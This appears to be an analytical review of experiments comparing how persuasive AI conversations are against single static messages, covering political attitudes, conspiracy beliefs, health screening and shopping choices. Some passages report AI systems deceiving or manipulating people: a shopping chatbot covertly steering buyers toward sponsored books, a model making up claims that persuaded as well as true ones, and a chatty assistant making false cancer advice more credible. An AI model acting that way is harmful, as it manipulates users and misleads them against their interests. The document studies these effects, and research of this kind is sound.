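The researchers contacted participants again one to two months later, after new acts of violence had prompted new theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on theories about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. The researchers merged the fact-sheet and pet-chat groups for these analyses, so we can't tell from the follow-ups whether the conversation's effect lasted longer than the fact sheet's.

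### The same five arguments as an essay, a chat and a game

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, used the same arguments in all three formats they compared, but had only 43 participants. They recruited them through university advertisements and word of mouth, and most were between 18 and 34. Each participant learned about either recycling or public transit. Fourteen read an essay by GPT-4.1, 14 talked with a chatbot, and 15 played a text-based game in which they steered a character through a story by picking or typing actions.

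The researchers fixed five arguments for each topic and paired each with one fact, such as that recycling aluminum saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make it new. They checked that the essays covered all five. In the chat and the game, software tracked which facts had come up, and participants could end the session only after all of them had. The essays argued for a conclusion, unlike Costello's fact sheets.

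The attitude results are self-reported. After the session, participants said whether the topic had become more important to them, less important, or neither. In the chat group, 11 of 14 people (79%) said more important, compared with four of 14 (29%) in the essay group and 14% of those who played the game. The difference between chat and essay is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. The chat and essay groups differed less on the other two questions. In both groups, 29% said they were more inclined to act. In the chat group, 69% said they now believed more strongly that recycling or public transit helps, compared with 57% in the essay group, a gap that could easily be chance.

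A reported change in attitude is weaker evidence than a measured one. Alavi and colleagues asked participants before the session to rate how important the topic was to them on a five-point scale, but relied on participants' own judgment of whether their attitudes had changed. The chat group gave higher average ratings than the essay group for enjoyment, engagement and trust, and people who have just enjoyed a conversation may overestimate how much it affected them. Many participants already recycled or took the bus regularly and said the session had mostly reinforced what they thought. The study had no control group.

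The researchers measured knowledge directly, with a five-question factual quiz 24 hours later. The chat group answered 2.93 questions correctly on average, the game group 2.60 and the essay group 2.07. This again favors conversation, but the differences were not statistically significant. The quiz also gives a reason to distrust self-reports, because game players rated their learning lower than essay readers did (3.30 out of 5 against 4.07) but scored higher on the quiz.

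Since the arguments were the same, the main difference between the chat and the essay, besides interactivity, was probably time. The average chat lasted nearly ten minutes, and in it the chatbot wrote about 534 words and the participant about 150. Essay readers only had to spend a minimum time reading, which the paper gives as 60 seconds in one place and three minutes in another. If most of them moved on soon after the minimum, the chat group spent several times as long on the same five facts.

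The game's results complicate any explanation based on interactivity alone. Players took almost twice as many turns as the chat group and read more than three times as much text, but they were the least likely to report that their views had changed. Seven players mentioned a lack of realism when explaining their answers, compared with four people in the chat group and none in the essay group.

### Persuasion by a shopping assistant

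*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* can't show whether conversations persuade more than static messages. It combines 12 results, seven from static messages and five from conversations, and all of them compare an AI with a human persuader. If the AI had a larger advantage in the conversations, the reason could be that AI persuades better when it can reply, or that humans are worse at arguing live than at writing an essay. Only an experiment that randomly assigns participants to the two formats can separate these explanations.

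*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) assigned people at random and measured their choices instead of their attitudes. In its two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of eBooks browsed a real catalog and picked a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

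One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of them chose a sponsored book. Another group used a chatbot instructed to steer them toward sponsored books, and 61.2% chose one. The search page contained no text written to persuade anyone, so the difference can't be attributed to conversation alone.

In a third group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book. That is 4.4 percentage points more than with the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. So nearly all of the gap between the search page and the persuasive chatbot came from the instruction to persuade rather than the chat format.

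The experiment still doesn't show whether the chatbot needed the conversation to persuade. To find out, Salvi and colleagues would have needed a search page with an enthusiastic description of each sponsored book, written by the same model. If 55% of shoppers had chosen a sponsored book from that page, conversation would account for only about 6 of the 39 percentage points between the chatbot and the plain search page.

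## Can both sets of results be right?

Hackenburg and colleagues write that their finding "contrasts sharply" with those of smaller recent studies. Part of the contrast comes from how people describe the smaller studies. Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, for example, summarize Havin and Kleinman's Israeli experiment as finding that paragraphs were "just as effective" as conversation. The experiment compared two groups of 50 people and found no significant difference between them, which is a much weaker result.

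### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, by convention less than 5% of the time. A difference that isn't significant may mean that the formats persuade equally well, or that the study was too small to tell them apart. The standard error of the gap measures how far the gap in a sample typically strays from the true one. For two groups of n people whose answers have a standard deviation of s, it is:

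standard error = s × √(2/n)

The invented experiment on congestion charges had 1,000 people in each group. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap between two groups is about 1.1 percentage points (pp). Suppose the conversation had beaten the static message by 1 pp. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1.2 to +3.2 pp. It includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes 3 pp, about the size of conversation's lead in the British experiments.

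Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires a real gap of about 2.8 standard errors. In the invented experiment that is 3.1 pp, so even with 1,000 people per group, the researchers would miss a true gap of 2 pp more than half the time.

Real experiments do better by asking people about their attitudes beforehand, so that the analysis can account for existing differences. In the cancer screening trial, intentions to do a stool test had a standard deviation of 32.8 points before the treatment. After Sehgal and colleagues accounted for those starting answers, the unexplained spread was 21.5 points.

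To show that two formats are equally persuasive, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest gap they would still call negligible. Then they test separately whether conversation could be better by more than the margin and whether it could be worse by more than the margin. They can claim equivalence only if they rule out both, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval for the difference fitting entirely within the margin. With a margin of 2 pp, the invented experiment fails to show equivalence because its 90% interval runs from −0.8 to +2.8 pp.

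### How large a lead could each study have missed?

Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. To see whether the smaller studies contradict this, we can apply those percentages to the effect of each study's own static messages to get the expected lead for conversation, then check whether the study's data rule out a lead of that size.

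Argyle and colleagues found effects of 2.5 to 4 pp, so a conversation that was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message would have beaten it by only 1.0 to 2.1 pp. They calculated that they could detect a gap of about 1.5 pp. If that assumes the usual 80% power, one of their experiments would miss a gap of 1.0 pp about half the time, and both would miss it about a quarter of the time, but they would rarely miss a gap of 2.1 pp. Their results are therefore consistent with a gap near 1.0 pp but hard to reconcile with one near 2.1 pp.

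If conversation added about 3 pp on every topic, Argyle and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it, so a fixed bonus of that size contradicts their results. The two sets of results are compatible only if conversation adds less where the message itself persuades less. The AI did persuade people much less in the American experiments. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own view or, if they had none, for a side chosen for them, so the closest British comparison is with people who initially disagreed. Conversation moved those people by 15.2 pp on average, about four to six times as much as the American effects. The issues also differed. Argyle and colleagues chose immigration and school politics because they were divisive and prominent, while Hackenburg and colleagues used about 700 issues, many of them narrower, and chose the first ten partly because they had moderate public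 support.

The cancer trial is the only one of these studies with an equivalence test. Sehgal and colleagues added it after the fact, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, or 4.3 pp for stool tests and 3.4 pp for colonoscopies. The two AI formats failed it on both outcomes, for opposite reasons:

- On stool tests, the chatbot's lead of 0.9 pp had a 90% interval from −3.1 to +4.8. The chatbot might have been better by more than the margin.
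- On colonoscopies, the chatbot was 1.3 pp behind, with an interval from −4.5 to +1.9. The data ruled out a lead above the margin, but the chatbot might have been worse by more than the margin.

If the question is only whether conversation has a large advantage, the colonoscopy result is therefore more informative than the failed equivalence test suggests. But the equivalence margin was wide. The AI pamphlet raised colonoscopy intentions by 5.9 pp, so a chatbot that raised them by 3.4 pp more would have been 58% more persuasive and still counted as equivalent.

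The 95% intervals allow the conversation a lead over the pamphlet of up to 5.6 pp on stool tests and 2.5 pp on colonoscopies, each about 43% of the pamphlet's effect. The trial is therefore just consistent with a conversation that was 41% more persuasive than the pamphlet, but not with one that was 52% more persuasive. Sehgal and colleagues had planned for 1,096 participants but analyzed 915, because they struggled to find more people who had never been screened. The width of the colonoscopy interval implies that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5.5 pp, nearly the pamphlet's whole effect.

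Walter gives p-values for the movement within each group, which let us estimate rough standard errors. The AI conversations moved people 0.144 steps toward the middle of the seven-point scale (p = 0.016), which implies a standard error of about 0.06. If the standard error for the text was similar, the difference between the formats (conversation minus text) has a 95% interval from about −0.27 to +0.07 steps, or −4.4 to +1.1 pp. A 41% lead over the text would be 1.7 pp, which is outside the interval.

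Without a control group, though, we don't know how much of the text's 0.243-step shift was persuasion. If 0.1 steps came from people drifting back to the middle, the text's effect was about 0.14 steps, and a lead of 0.07 steps would make the conversation almost 50% more persuasive. Walter's data therefore rule out a lead of 3 percentage points, but we can't learn much from them about the lead as a percentage of the text's effect.

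Havin and Kleinman's experiment leaves a wide range of differences between chats and paragraphs possible. Their chats changed 0.8 pp more answers than their paragraphs did. If we treat all 250 answers in a group as independent, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −6 to +8 pp. But each person gave five answers, which may resemble each other. In the extreme case, where a person's five answers carry no more information than one, the interval runs from about −15 to +16 pp. At the upper end of that interval, the chats would have changed nearly twice as many answers as the paragraphs.

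The next table collects these calculations. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% interval for conversation's lead over a single message. For Argyle and colleagues, this figure assumes an observed gap of zero.

| Study and outcome | Effect of static message (pp) | Lead if conversation were 41% to 52% more persuasive (pp) | Largest lead the data allow (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, two policy issues | 2.5 to 4 | 1.0 to 2.1 | about 1.1 to 1.4 |
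| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | 12.9 | 5.3 to 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, colonoscopy | 5.9 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Walter, immigration | 4.1 (no control group) | 1.7 to 2.1 | about 1.1 |
| Havin and Kleinman, answers changed | 18.4 (no control group) | 7.5 to 9.6 | about 8 to 16 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for conversation's lead over a single message, with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A p-value that small means the lead is at least 3.3 standard errors, so the lower end of its 95% interval is at least 40% of the estimated lead. That lower end is at least about 1.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.5 for GPT-4.5.

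In the study of essays and chats about recycling and transit, Alavi and colleagues had only 14 people in each of those groups. With groups this small, two percentages have to differ by around 37 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Any significant difference is therefore likely to be an overestimate, including the chat's 50-point lead in the share of participants who said the topic had become more important to them. Nobody in any group reported a decrease on this question or either of the others, which suggests that participants were inclined to report a change in the expected direction.

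### Do the designs explain the split?

Conversation finished ahead in the first three studies in the table below, and the other four found no clear difference.

| Study | Static text | Conversation | Minutes (text / conversation) | Same arguments in both? | Model | Topic | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words | 7 turns on average | about 1 / 9 | not controlled | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | British political issues | no persuasive conversation |
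| Costello and colleagues | 450 to 470 words | at least 5 rounds | about 2 / 7 | facts similar for Kirk, not for Trump; text didn't argue | Gemini | conspiracy theories | chat about cats and dogs |
| Alavi and colleagues | essay | 534 words from the chatbot | minimum of 1 or 3 / nearly 10 | yes, five set arguments | GPT-4.1 (essay) | recycling, public transit | none |
| Argyle and colleagues | one message | 6 turns | a few at most for either | yes, judging by summaries | GPT-4 | immigration, politics in schools | text or chat about board games |
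| Sehgal and colleagues (cancer trial) | 642 words requested | 1,226 words from the chatbot | 3.5 / 6.5 | not controlled | GPT-4.1 | cancer screening | short story |
| Walter | list of ten arguments | chat of about 6 minutes | unknown / about 6 | yes, the same list | GPT-4o | immigration | none |
| Havin and Kleinman | five paragraphs | no limit | unknown | not controlled | GPT-4 | five Israeli policy questions | none |

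The choice of model doesn't explain why the results differ, since both sets include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The type of control group doesn't explain it either, because its effect cancels out when we compare conversations with single messages.

The difference in time fits the results better. The conversations took about nine times as long as the text in the British experiments and more than three times as long in the conspiracy experiments, but less than twice as long in the cancer trial. In the American policy experiments, both formats took a few minutes at most. The table can't show why longer exchanges might persuade more, because the studies also differ in topic, country and the quality of the static text.

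The quality of the text may matter a good deal. In the conspiracy experiments, people read a fact sheet that didn't argue for anything. In the cancer trial, the pamphlet had advantages over an ordinary leaflet. GPT-4.1 wrote it with the full JAMA patient page in its instructions, while the trial's description of the chatbot's instructions mentions only the participant's details and the ten-step interviewing guide. Readers also had to spend at least three minutes on the pamphlet, and Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the effect of static materials when people are free to skim.

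Matching the arguments doesn't reliably remove the advantage of conversation. Of the three studies that matched them, two found no advantage, but the smallest, by Alavi and colleagues, did find one.

### The existing meta-analysis answers a different question

Researchers can often settle conflicting results by pooling them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pools 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and includes a test of format. The difference between static messages and conversations was −0.048 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.200 to +0.101 and a p-value of .525. This interval is too wide to show that conversation adds nothing, since it includes differences of up to 0.2 standard deviations in one direction and 0.1 in the other.

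But all 12 results compare an AI with a human persuader, so the test shows only whether the AI's advantage over humans is larger in conversation than in writing. Suppose an AI and a human each move people by 7 pp in writing and 10 pp in conversation. Conversation adds 3 pp for both, but the AI's advantage is zero in both formats, so the meta-analysis would find no difference between formats.

Even as a test of the AI's edge, it is imprecise. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval runs from an edge 2.5 pp smaller in conversation to one 5 pp larger. The test also includes eight static results and four conversational ones, but the researchers' list of studies has seven and five, and they don't explain the difference.

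The researchers also ran a model that included format, topic and AI model together. In it, static messages were 0.494 standard deviations less persuasive than conversations, a very large and highly significant difference. But the model estimates six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitting, meaning that it fits chance features of these particular studies.

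The studies allow little direct comparison between the two formats. All the results for Claude come from conversations, and all those for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from static messages. Only GPT-4 models were tested in both formats, but the conversations were political debates and the static messages were about health. The estimate of −0.494 depends heavily on the four GPT-4 results.

The literature search ended on May 22, 2025, before most of the experiments in the design table came out. The main problem is that the researchers included only studies with a human persuader, and a later search would not have fixed that.

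### The range the studies allow together

Without a meta-analysis that compares the two formats directly, we can still check whether one simple rule fits all the studies in which the text argued for a position. Conversation might add a fixed number of points to the effect of a message, or multiply that effect by a fixed factor.

A lead of a fixed number of percentage points barely fits both sets of results. The British data fit only a lead of at least 1.2 to 1.5 pp, while the data from Argyle and colleagues fit a lead of at most about 1.1 to 1.4 pp, and Walter's fit at most about 1.1 pp. The overlap is small and depends on rough calculations of both the lower and upper limits.

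The results are easier to reconcile if conversation is more persuasive than a message by a fixed percentage. To fit the British data, that percentage must be at least 17% to 21%. The cancer trial is consistent with up to 43%, and the American policy experiments with up to 26% or 56%, depending on whether the message moved people by 4 pp or 2.5 pp. Walter's upper limit is about 28% if all the movement was persuasion, and higher if some of it was drift. An advantage of 20% to 40% over a good message would be consistent with nearly all of the results. For a message with an effect of 7 pp, conversation would add about 1.4 to 2.8 pp.

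The experiments differ in design, so conversation's true lead over a single message probably differs between them too. Outside the conspiracy experiments, the observed leads run from −1.7 pp in Walter's experiment to +3.6 pp with GPT-4.5, and most of the negative ones are small enough to be chance. A lead of zero remains plausible for short conversations on entrenched issues, and 3 to 4 pp is plausible for long conversations on a wide range of political issues. Leads of 5 to 7 pp appear only in the conspiracy experiments, where the text stated facts without making a case.

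By these estimates, a single message that makes an argument is at least about two thirds as persuasive as a conversation, and on some topics equally persuasive.

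## What in a conversation does the persuading?

A conversation with a chatbot usually contains more text than a single message, and the AI can use it to answer the participant's own objections. The participant also has to think of replies. People may argue less with a machine than with a person, and may trust it more because it sounds friendly. Any of these could help explain why conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message in the British experiments, but only some of them need a second turn. A single response can be long, friendly and full of facts, but it can't respond to an objection the reader thinks of while reading.

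### The amount of information

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims the AI made in each conversation, which was their measure of information density. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions for each conversation. One was to present a lot of facts and evidence. Others included telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values, and a basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to use facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp compared with 8.3 pp for the basic one. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 pp of persuasion (plausible range 0.23 to 0.38).

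Information density explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effects, and 75% among models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 that their developers had trained extensively before release. To get these figures, the researchers estimated the average number of claims in each experimental condition, then compared how well this number predicted attitudes with how well a statistical model could predict them from full details of the condition. The 44% is therefore a share of the differences between conditions, such as between one AI model and another, and not of the differences in how much individual participants changed their minds.

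This evidence falls short of showing that the claims themselves persuade, because the researchers randomized instructions and not numbers of claims. An AI that has to use facts may also write clearer arguments. Some simple arithmetic suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation:

- When a reward model picked the replies of two Llama models, their conversations gained 1.15 claims and 2.32 pp of persuasion. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims account for only about 0.35 pp.
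- To account for conversation's lead over the static message at the same rate, the conversations would have needed 10 to 12 more claims than the messages, but the average conversation in the study had only 5.6 claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more than the average, though their 200-word messages would have contained some claims too.

(The published paper gives the effect of GPT-4o's message as 6.1 pp, lower than the 7.2 pp derived earlier from the percentages. With that figure, the message has 67% of the conversation's effect instead of 71%.)

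The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong.

### An AI that had to write like a person

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of text more directly. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI was more persuasive than all of them. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds to respond, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly.

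In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took this advantage away from some of the AI persuaders by making them wait about 92 seconds before each reply and setting a target of 51 words. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the instructed length every day, and the average ended at 55 words. They also brought back 43 of the debaters after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

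The next table compares the three. Total words is reply length multiplied by the number of turns. The debaters' number of claims is an estimate based on the finding that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Turns | Words in total | Claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | about 13.9 |
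| Constrained AI | 55 | 6.4 | about 350 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | about 280 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |

The constraint reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 percentage points (plausible range 2.8 to 5.5) but hardly changed the number of turns, so turns can't explain that part of the effect. The constrained AI still kept about 70% of the effect with less than a fifth of the words (about 330 in total if it had hit its target length exactly). It made 25 fewer claims, which works out to a loss of about 0.17 points per claim. That is a little over half the rate in the 2025 study, where conversations contained far fewer claims. Extra claims seem to matter less when there are already many.

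Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. This explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When they included the numbers of claims and words in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

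The participants' ratings also fit this account. Under the constraint, their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7.

Length and speed changed together, however, so the 4.2 pp can't be attributed to length alone. Participants spent about ten minutes per conversation waiting for the constrained AI to reply, long enough to get bored or think of counterarguments. Short replies also leave less room to respond to what the participant wrote, which may be why people felt less understood. Testing length and speed separately would have required one group that got short replies immediately and another that got long replies after a delay.

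After coaching, the debaters persuaded people exactly as well as the constrained AI did, with fewer than half as many claims and fewer turns, which is hard to reconcile with any account that relies on claims alone.

The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Each could also work in a single message.

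A typical single response would supply much less information than a conversation, though. At the unconstrained AI's rate, a 294-word reply contains about 6 of the 37 claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. If the same pattern held below 12 claims, a text with 6 would have an effect of about 7 pp. That is close to the 6.1 and 6.9 pp effects of single messages in 2025, but the estimate rests on only two conditions, and the two studies used different models and issues.

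The health trials fit this account fairly well. In the vaccine trial, the chatbots had no advantage and wrote about as much as the official materials contained. In the cancer trial, the chatbot's text was longer. If that doubled the number of claims, we would expect a gain of a few points at most, which the trial was too small to detect reliably.

### The same facts in an article and a chatbot

If a conversation persuades mainly through the information in it, the format should matter little when the information is the same. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Some participants read articles by GPT-4o that refuted rumors about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. Others talked with a GPT-4o chatbot that followed a script, presented the same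 arguments, asked for a reaction and answered follow-up questions. Control groups read or chatted about other voting topics. Everyone then read real published articles that spread the rumors.

With both formats combined, the refutations reduced agreement with the rumors by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the effect remained in a follow-up after the election. The articles reduced belief in the rumors about as much as the chatbot did, but the chatbot seemed to raise trust in the election somewhat more.

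This comparison is less precise than the size of the study suggests, because the researchers assigned about 90% of participants to the chatbot, leaving only 624 people in the article groups, including their controls. Scaling up the reported standard error to account for these smaller groups gives a margin of error of about a third of a point on the 10-point scale for the gap between formats, which is as large as the whole effect. Linegar and colleagues say that their design can reveal only large differences between the formats. The chatbot's script also limited how freely it could respond, so a more flexible chatbot might have done better.

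### Answering the person's own objections

A chatbot can ask why somebody holds a view and then address that reason. *Just the facts* tested which features of such a conversation matter by having GPT-4 try to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy theories. Each of eight groups had a different version of the conversation. The AI still reduced belief in the theories when the researchers told participants that it wanted to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when it was concise, and when it only offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

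In an analysis of the AI's strategies, only reasoning-based tactics significantly accounted for the change in belief. Participants who said they had been persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. The study concludes that the dialogues work mainly by giving people factual counterarguments to their specific reasons for believing the theory.

This experiment gives strong evidence that facts matter, but weaker evidence that tailoring them does. In all eight versions, GPT-4 talked with the participant and could see what they wrote. No group read counterevidence in a static text, so we can't tell whether the right facts would have been enough without the participant's replies.

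In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022), Altay, Schwartz and colleagues tried to persuade people that genetically modified organisms are safe, and compared a chatbot with text shown all at once. The chatbot predates the use of large language models for this purpose, and participants used it to choose the arguments most relevant to them. A short message about the scientific consensus improved attitudes compared with a control message. Rebuttals of the most common objections improved them much more, both when participants chose rebuttals in the chatbot and when they saw all of them at once.

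A static text can answer objections if the writer can anticipate them. This is easier for genetically modified food, where many people share the same few worries, than for conspiracy theories that are a few days old. The fact sheet about the Trump shooting, for example, left out the claim that the attack was staged. The preprint of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study cites Altay and colleagues among the works that consider conversation a uniquely persuasive format. Altay's team starts from the premise that discussion convinces people better than one-way messages, but in their experiment, reading all the rebuttals also made attitudes much more positive.

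Researchers can also test the value of tailoring by telling the AI about the participant in advance. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving the AI the participant's initial attitude and written explanation, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal information, and using a reward model that took such information into account. The information included age, gender, education, politics and trust in AI. Overall, personalization added 0.43 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, a gain of about 5%, and no single method added more than 1 pp.

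That small gain measures only how much it helps the AI to know people's views before a conversation, not the value of replying to them, because people in the non-personalized conversations could still tell the AI what they thought. When the AI writes a single message, that advance information is all the information it has about the reader. In the first British experiment, 749 of the 1,503 people who read a static message got a personalized one, which GPT-4o wrote knowing their attitude and their explanation of it. The conversations still persuaded people more than the messages as a whole did, so knowing the reader's initial reasons didn't close the gap, although it may have narrowed it slightly.

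Knowledge of the person may matter more when the goal is a practical decision. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview, describes a comparison between GPT-4 and human persuaders. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a person and made more arguments. The researcher says a main reason for its success was its concrete practical help, such as naming vegan brands or universities to attend. GPT-4 was more persuasive even though the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the participant. A single response could include the same practical help if the prompt describes the user's situation.

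### Thinking it through

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they go by cues such as how expert the source seems or how many arguments there are. People are more likely to think carefully if they care about the issue and have enough time and knowledge. According to the model, careful thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, and the changes of mind it produces last longer.

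If having to reply makes people think harder, conversation should persuade more than reading, at least when the arguments are good. Conversations that leave more of the thinking to the participant should do better still, and their effects should last longer. These predictions have done poorly:

- Argyle and colleagues predicted this order, but their motivational interview, which left most of the thinking to participants, was often the weakest treatment.
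- One of the eight instructions in the 2025 study was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views before making arguments. It produced the longest exchanges. In the first experiment, participants without personalization wrote 7.9 messages on average, compared with 6.8 when the AI focused on facts. But deep canvassing persuaded people significantly less than the basic instruction did.
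- In the vaccine trial, the effect of the official materials lasted 45 days and the effects of the chatbots didn't.

These results don't refute the model, because participants may not have thought harder when they had to reply, or may have used the extra thought to find flaws in the arguments. The model also fits other results well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it predicts that substantive information can be especially persuasive. *Just the facts* found larger effects in people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own views, as we would expect if people weigh the evidence instead of following cues. But people can think carefully about a text without replying to it.

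### Listening and exchanging stories

The best evidence that two-way exchange matters comes from canvassing. In 2020, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments in which canvassers talked with American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. When the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, otherwise identical conversations slightly reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months.

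These were face-to-face conversations about prejudice, while most AI experiments are text chats about policy. Listening seems to add little persuasion in text chats. In the 2026 study, 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations moved attitudes by 6.9 pp, 5.9 pp less than the AI. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a recent large study in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

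The comparison within the 2026 study is weak because people weren't randomly assigned to persuaders who told stories or persuaders who used facts. The canvassing trials are better designed, and they suggest that exchanging experiences can persuade people when arguments don't. A single response can tell a story, but an exchange also requires the other person to share an experience.

### Less arguing back

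People may resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with another participant, but a language model wrote the replies for both groups and argued against each participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

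Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. Someone who doesn't hope to change the other's mind has less reason to defend their own view.

Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and people may care much less about when to exercise than about immigration. AI can also persuade people without being labeled as AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that AI dialogues weakened conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought their partner was human. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI, and the AI was still more persuasive.

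More importantly, this research compares one conversation partner with another, so it doesn't show that people argue less in a conversation than when reading. Arguing with a text persuades no one, so a reader has as little reason to argue as someone talking with an AI. If Tomaino is right, the AI label removes a disadvantage of conversations with people, but that wouldn't explain why a conversation with an AI persuades more than a message from the same AI.

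Conversation could also reduce counterarguing by leaving people less opportunity to evaluate claims critically. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have had this effect. One long response could overwhelm a reader in the same way. But attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and about 14% of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Both remainders are small and uncertain, so they are only modest evidence against this explanation.

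### A conversational manner

A friendly, conversational style can increase trust in what an AI says after only one response. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar) reports an experiment with 477 people, which McVerry (2026) describes in more detail in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one prompt from a list and received a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the chatbot was.

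Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with the negative machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to use this shortcut. Some participants could click a button to check the answer, and those who did trusted it less. A small warning icon without a button didn't reduce their trust.

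This effect appeared without a second turn, so the style of a single response can influence how much people believe it. However, Liao and Sundar measured credibility, and people who find a source credible don't always change their attitudes. In the vaccine trial, the chatbot with shorter, more conversational replies was less persuasive than the default chatbot. Because its replies differed in both length and style, a friendly manner may still have helped, but not enough to make up for the shorter replies.

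### Which mechanisms need turns?

The table rates each mechanism by how well the evidence supports it and by whether one response could supply it.

| Mechanism | Evidence that it persuades | Could a single response supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| More facts and arguments | Strong, though no experiment has varied only the number of claims | Yes, if the response is long and people read it |
| Answers to objections | Good for counterevidence, weak for tailoring it | Yes, for common objections and those in the user's prompt |
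| Thinking harder because of having to reply | Weak | No, though a reader can think hard without replying |
| Exchanging stories and listening | Good in face-to-face canvassing, weak in text | No |
| Arguing less because the partner is an AI | Some, compared with a human partner | Probably, since a reader has nobody to argue with |
| A conversational manner | Good for trust, unclear for attitudes | Yes |

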